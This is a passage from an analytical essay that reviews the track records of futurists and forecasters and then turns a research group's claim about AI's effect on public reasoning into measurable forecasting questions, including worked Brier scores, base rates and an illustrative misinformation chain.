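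Luu chose the successful predictors from memory, so some of them may have been lucky. Luu's argument also needs adapting for public reasoning, because Yegge and Microsoft's leaders were making predictions about software, their own field. Negroponte knew digital technology as well as they did, but his forecast about nationalism depended on politics.

Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, reached a milder verdict in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (2022). The consultancy Arb Research had graded predictions for him from the non-fiction of three science-fiction writers. Most of the predictions were for at least 30 years ahead. Excluding ambiguous cases and near misses, 44% of Isaac Asimov's predictions were right, 47% of Arthur C. Clarke's and 32% of Robert Heinlein's. Asimov impressed Karnofsky by predicting in 1964 that people would read documents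 on their phone screens.

Luu counts near misses as misses, which explains part of the disagreement but not most of it. If every ambiguous case and near miss in Arb's data counts as wrong, the scores fall only to 35%, 40% and 28%. The two projects also graded different people, and Arb was more generous about what counts as a prediction. It marked a statement that something "may well" happen as right, while Luu would have excluded it as impossible to refute.

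Karnofsky and Luu's dispute over Kurzweil is easier to judge because it concerns the same man. Karnofsky called his record between "mediocre" and "fine", relying partly on volunteers who had graded 105 of his predictions for 2019. Karnofsky counted "weakly true" grades as successes, but failures still outnumbered successes by almost three to one. Luu found that only three of the 105 had an average grade that rounded to "true". Other ways of combining the grades give higher totals, but none makes the record look good.

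Karnofsky distinguishes being wrong from being overconfident. His example is *The Year 2000* (1967), in which Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations they thought very likely by that year. Muehlhauser (2016) reports in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”* that a panel later judged about 45% of them accurate, although Kahn and Wiener seem to have expected 90 to 95%. Had they given each innovation a 90% chance, their average Brier score, where lower is better, would have been 0.45 × 0.01 + 0.55 × 0.81, or about 0.45. Giving each a 45% chance would have scored about 0.25, so the same list could have been much more useful with well-calibrated probabilities.

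Readers criticized both Arb's grades and its choice of writers. Heinlein predicted that an electronic "brain" would control all aircraft across a continent, and Arb first marked this right. After a reader objected, the data collector agreed to change the grade to ambiguous, but the reader still thought the prediction was plainly wrong. The collector also conceded that most entries fell far short of the standard for modern forecasting questions. Another reader suspected that the three writers had become classics partly because their predictions aged well, which would bias the sample toward accurate forecasters.

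In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer had a language model grade the predictions in one Asimov article. Ten of them matched predictions Arb had graded, and the model gave seven of those the same grade, though it was generally harsher. Nobody knows how well an ordinary informed person of the 1960s would have done on any of these lists, so we have no baseline for calling a record "fine" or "poor".

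Arb's figures contain a pattern that matters more here than the overall scores. Karnofsky reports predictions about technology itself separately, and subtracting them leaves the predictions about how technology would affect the economy or culture:

| Writer | Right about technology | Right about its effects |
|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 73% | 32% |
| Clarke | 51% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 41% | 19% |

All three did worse on effects, and a 1976 study found the same pattern in earlier forecasts. Some of these groups are small, and effects may be harder to grade. But even someone who accepts Karnofsky's milder view of futurists should trust forecasts about public reasoning less than forecasts about machines.

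### Turning Forethought's claim into questions

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, makes a forecast of this harder kind. It says people's ability to work out what is true is "decently likely" to become much better or much worse than it has ever been. It argues that people with good information and tools can recognise better ones, while people with bad ones find it harder to improve. AI adds further feedback loops, because models learn from text that earlier models wrote, and early products shape what users expect.

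In the past, pushing public reasoning steadily in one direction took a lot of human effort, and institutions had time to respond. Forethought expects AI to supply that effort cheaply and to change things faster than people can adapt. It acknowledges limits on how much public reasoning can improve or worsen, since some uncertainty never goes away and people are not infinitely suggestible.

The claim rules out very little because it has no date or measure, and both a golden age and a disaster would count in its favour. Whether change in a feedback loop keeps growing or dies out depends on the loop's strength. If each year's change is 1.2 times the last, a change of 1 point in the first year grows to about 6 points a year after ten years. If the multiplier is 0.8, it shrinks to about 0.1 points a year. Forethought gives reasons to expect a multiplier above 1 but doesn't estimate it.

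The table replaces the claim with questions that could have answers. The thresholds are only suggestions.

| Part of the claim | Question | Measure | Starting point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use | Will at least 30% of people get news from a chatbot each week in 2029? | The Reuters Institute's yearly survey | 7% in 2025 |
| Exposure | Will more than 5% of chatbot answers to a fixed list of public questions contain a serious error in 2029? | A yearly audit with the same questions and graders | None yet, so auditors would need to start in 2027 |
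| Effect per exposure | Will a trial completed by 2029 find that six months of chatbot use changes news knowledge by more than 0.2 standard deviations? | A randomised trial with at least 1,000 people | A fall of 0.19 when people left Facebook for four weeks |
| Adaptation | Will developers have fixed at least half of the errors from the 2028 audit within six months? | A repeat of the audit | No direct precedent; notes on X cut reposting by 46% once they appeared, but by only 12% overall |
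| Outcome | Will Americans' average score on a fixed political quiz rise or fall by more than 5 points between 2026 and 2031? | A survey like Pew's, repeated in both years | 51% around 1990 and 50% in 2007 |

Each question also needs a backup measure. Open Philanthropy warns that statistics an agency reliably collects at the time of a forecast may no longer exist when the forecast comes due.

A base rate gives a first estimate for the outcome question. Suppose scores on such a quiz never moved by 5 points in seven earlier five-year periods. One common rule adds 1 to the number of past events and 2 to the number of periods, which gives 1/9, or 11%, for the next period. Over five periods, the chance of at least one large change is 1 − (1 − 0.11)⁵, or about 45%. This formula assumes the periods are independent, but Forethought's feedback loops would make each period depend on earlier ones.

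If "decently likely" means 40%, Forethought's forecast can be scored against the base rate of 11%. If no large change occurs by 2031, Forethought's Brier score would be 0.16 and the base rate's would be 0.01. If one does occur, the scores would be 0.36 and 0.79.

### One chain with illustrative numbers

Consider how much chatbot errors might spread one false belief, say about the safety of a vaccine, during 2029. All the numbers below are invented to show the method:

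- 40% of adults ask chatbots about health.
- 10% of those people get a false answer on this subject.
- 70% of them did not already hold the false belief.
- 20% of that group come to believe it.
- 50% of the new believers still believe it at the end of the year, after corrections from doctors, friends or a better model.

The increase is 0.28% of adults (0.4 × 0.1 × 0.7 × 0.2 × 0.5). Correct answers reduce false belief. If half of the users get a correct answer, 30% of those held the false belief, and the remaining steps are the same, then 0.6% of adults (0.4 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.5) give up the belief. On these numbers, chatbots make the public slightly better informed.

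The estimate for harm is very uncertain. Suppose use, exposure, persuasion and persistence each independently have a 50% chance of matching the figure above, a 25% chance of being half as large and a 25% chance of being twice as large. The share of adults harmed could then be anywhere from 0.02% to 4.5%. The chance that it exceeds 1% is 37 in 256, or about 14%, and a grader could score that forecast.

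The chain can also include a feedback loop, in which false answers enter the training data of later models. If false answers become 20% more common each year as a result, the harm roughly doubles in four years, from 0.28% to 0.58%. The loop would make public reasoning much worse only if it were far stronger, affected many beliefs at once or strengthened several links together. It would also have to affect people who don't use chatbots, whom this chain leaves out.

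Forethought imagines tools that show where a claim came from and flag misleading rhetoric. One reader replied that the larger task may be motivating people to seek the truth at all, rather than giving them better tools. If so, the optimistic half of the forecast may repeat Gore's mistake. A forecast about these tools should start by estimating how many people would switch them on.

### Why AI may break the comparison

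Unlike the internet, which mostly carried statements that other people had written, a chatbot writes a new answer for each person, replies to objections and can out-argue champion debaters in text. That weakens the lesson about access and demand, since people who would never look up a policy paper may ask a chatbot a question while doing something else. So far, though, most of the effect of chatbots on opinions has faded within months, and covert arguments have had almost no effect.

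AI can also do some of the reasoning itself. In July 2026, Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that leading models had probably caught up with the best human forecasters on its benchmark. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the human scores came from a single exercise in 2024 and that the human forecasters had not competed since. The objection is fair, but it concerns only how the models rank against the best humans. Either way, good forecasts are becoming easier to get, which did not happen with the internet. It is less certain that officials and voters will use them, because Robin Hanson's betting markets also produced good forecasts that hardly anyone consulted for decades.

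A handful of companies control the most popular chatbots. A fault in one model can give the same wrong answer to hundreds of millions of people, whereas a false page on the early web misled only those who found it. People's errors would then no longer cancel out, which removes the main reason that crowds can be wise. Concentration also makes faults easier to fix, since a developer can correct a model for everyone at once and auditors have only a few products to check. The outcome would depend on a few companies' decisions, which are hard to predict from past averages.

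The speed of AI improvement may be the strongest reason for doubt. Researchers needed about a decade of stable technology to learn what broadband did to voting, but developers now replace a chatbot before a long trial of it can finish. The tournament forecasters also underestimated AI progress, which shows that extrapolating cautiously from current models can go badly wrong. Researchers could run the same trial every year with the newest model, measuring the effect on people's beliefs immediately afterwards and again six months later. After several rounds, they would know whether the effect per exposure was growing with the models' abilities.
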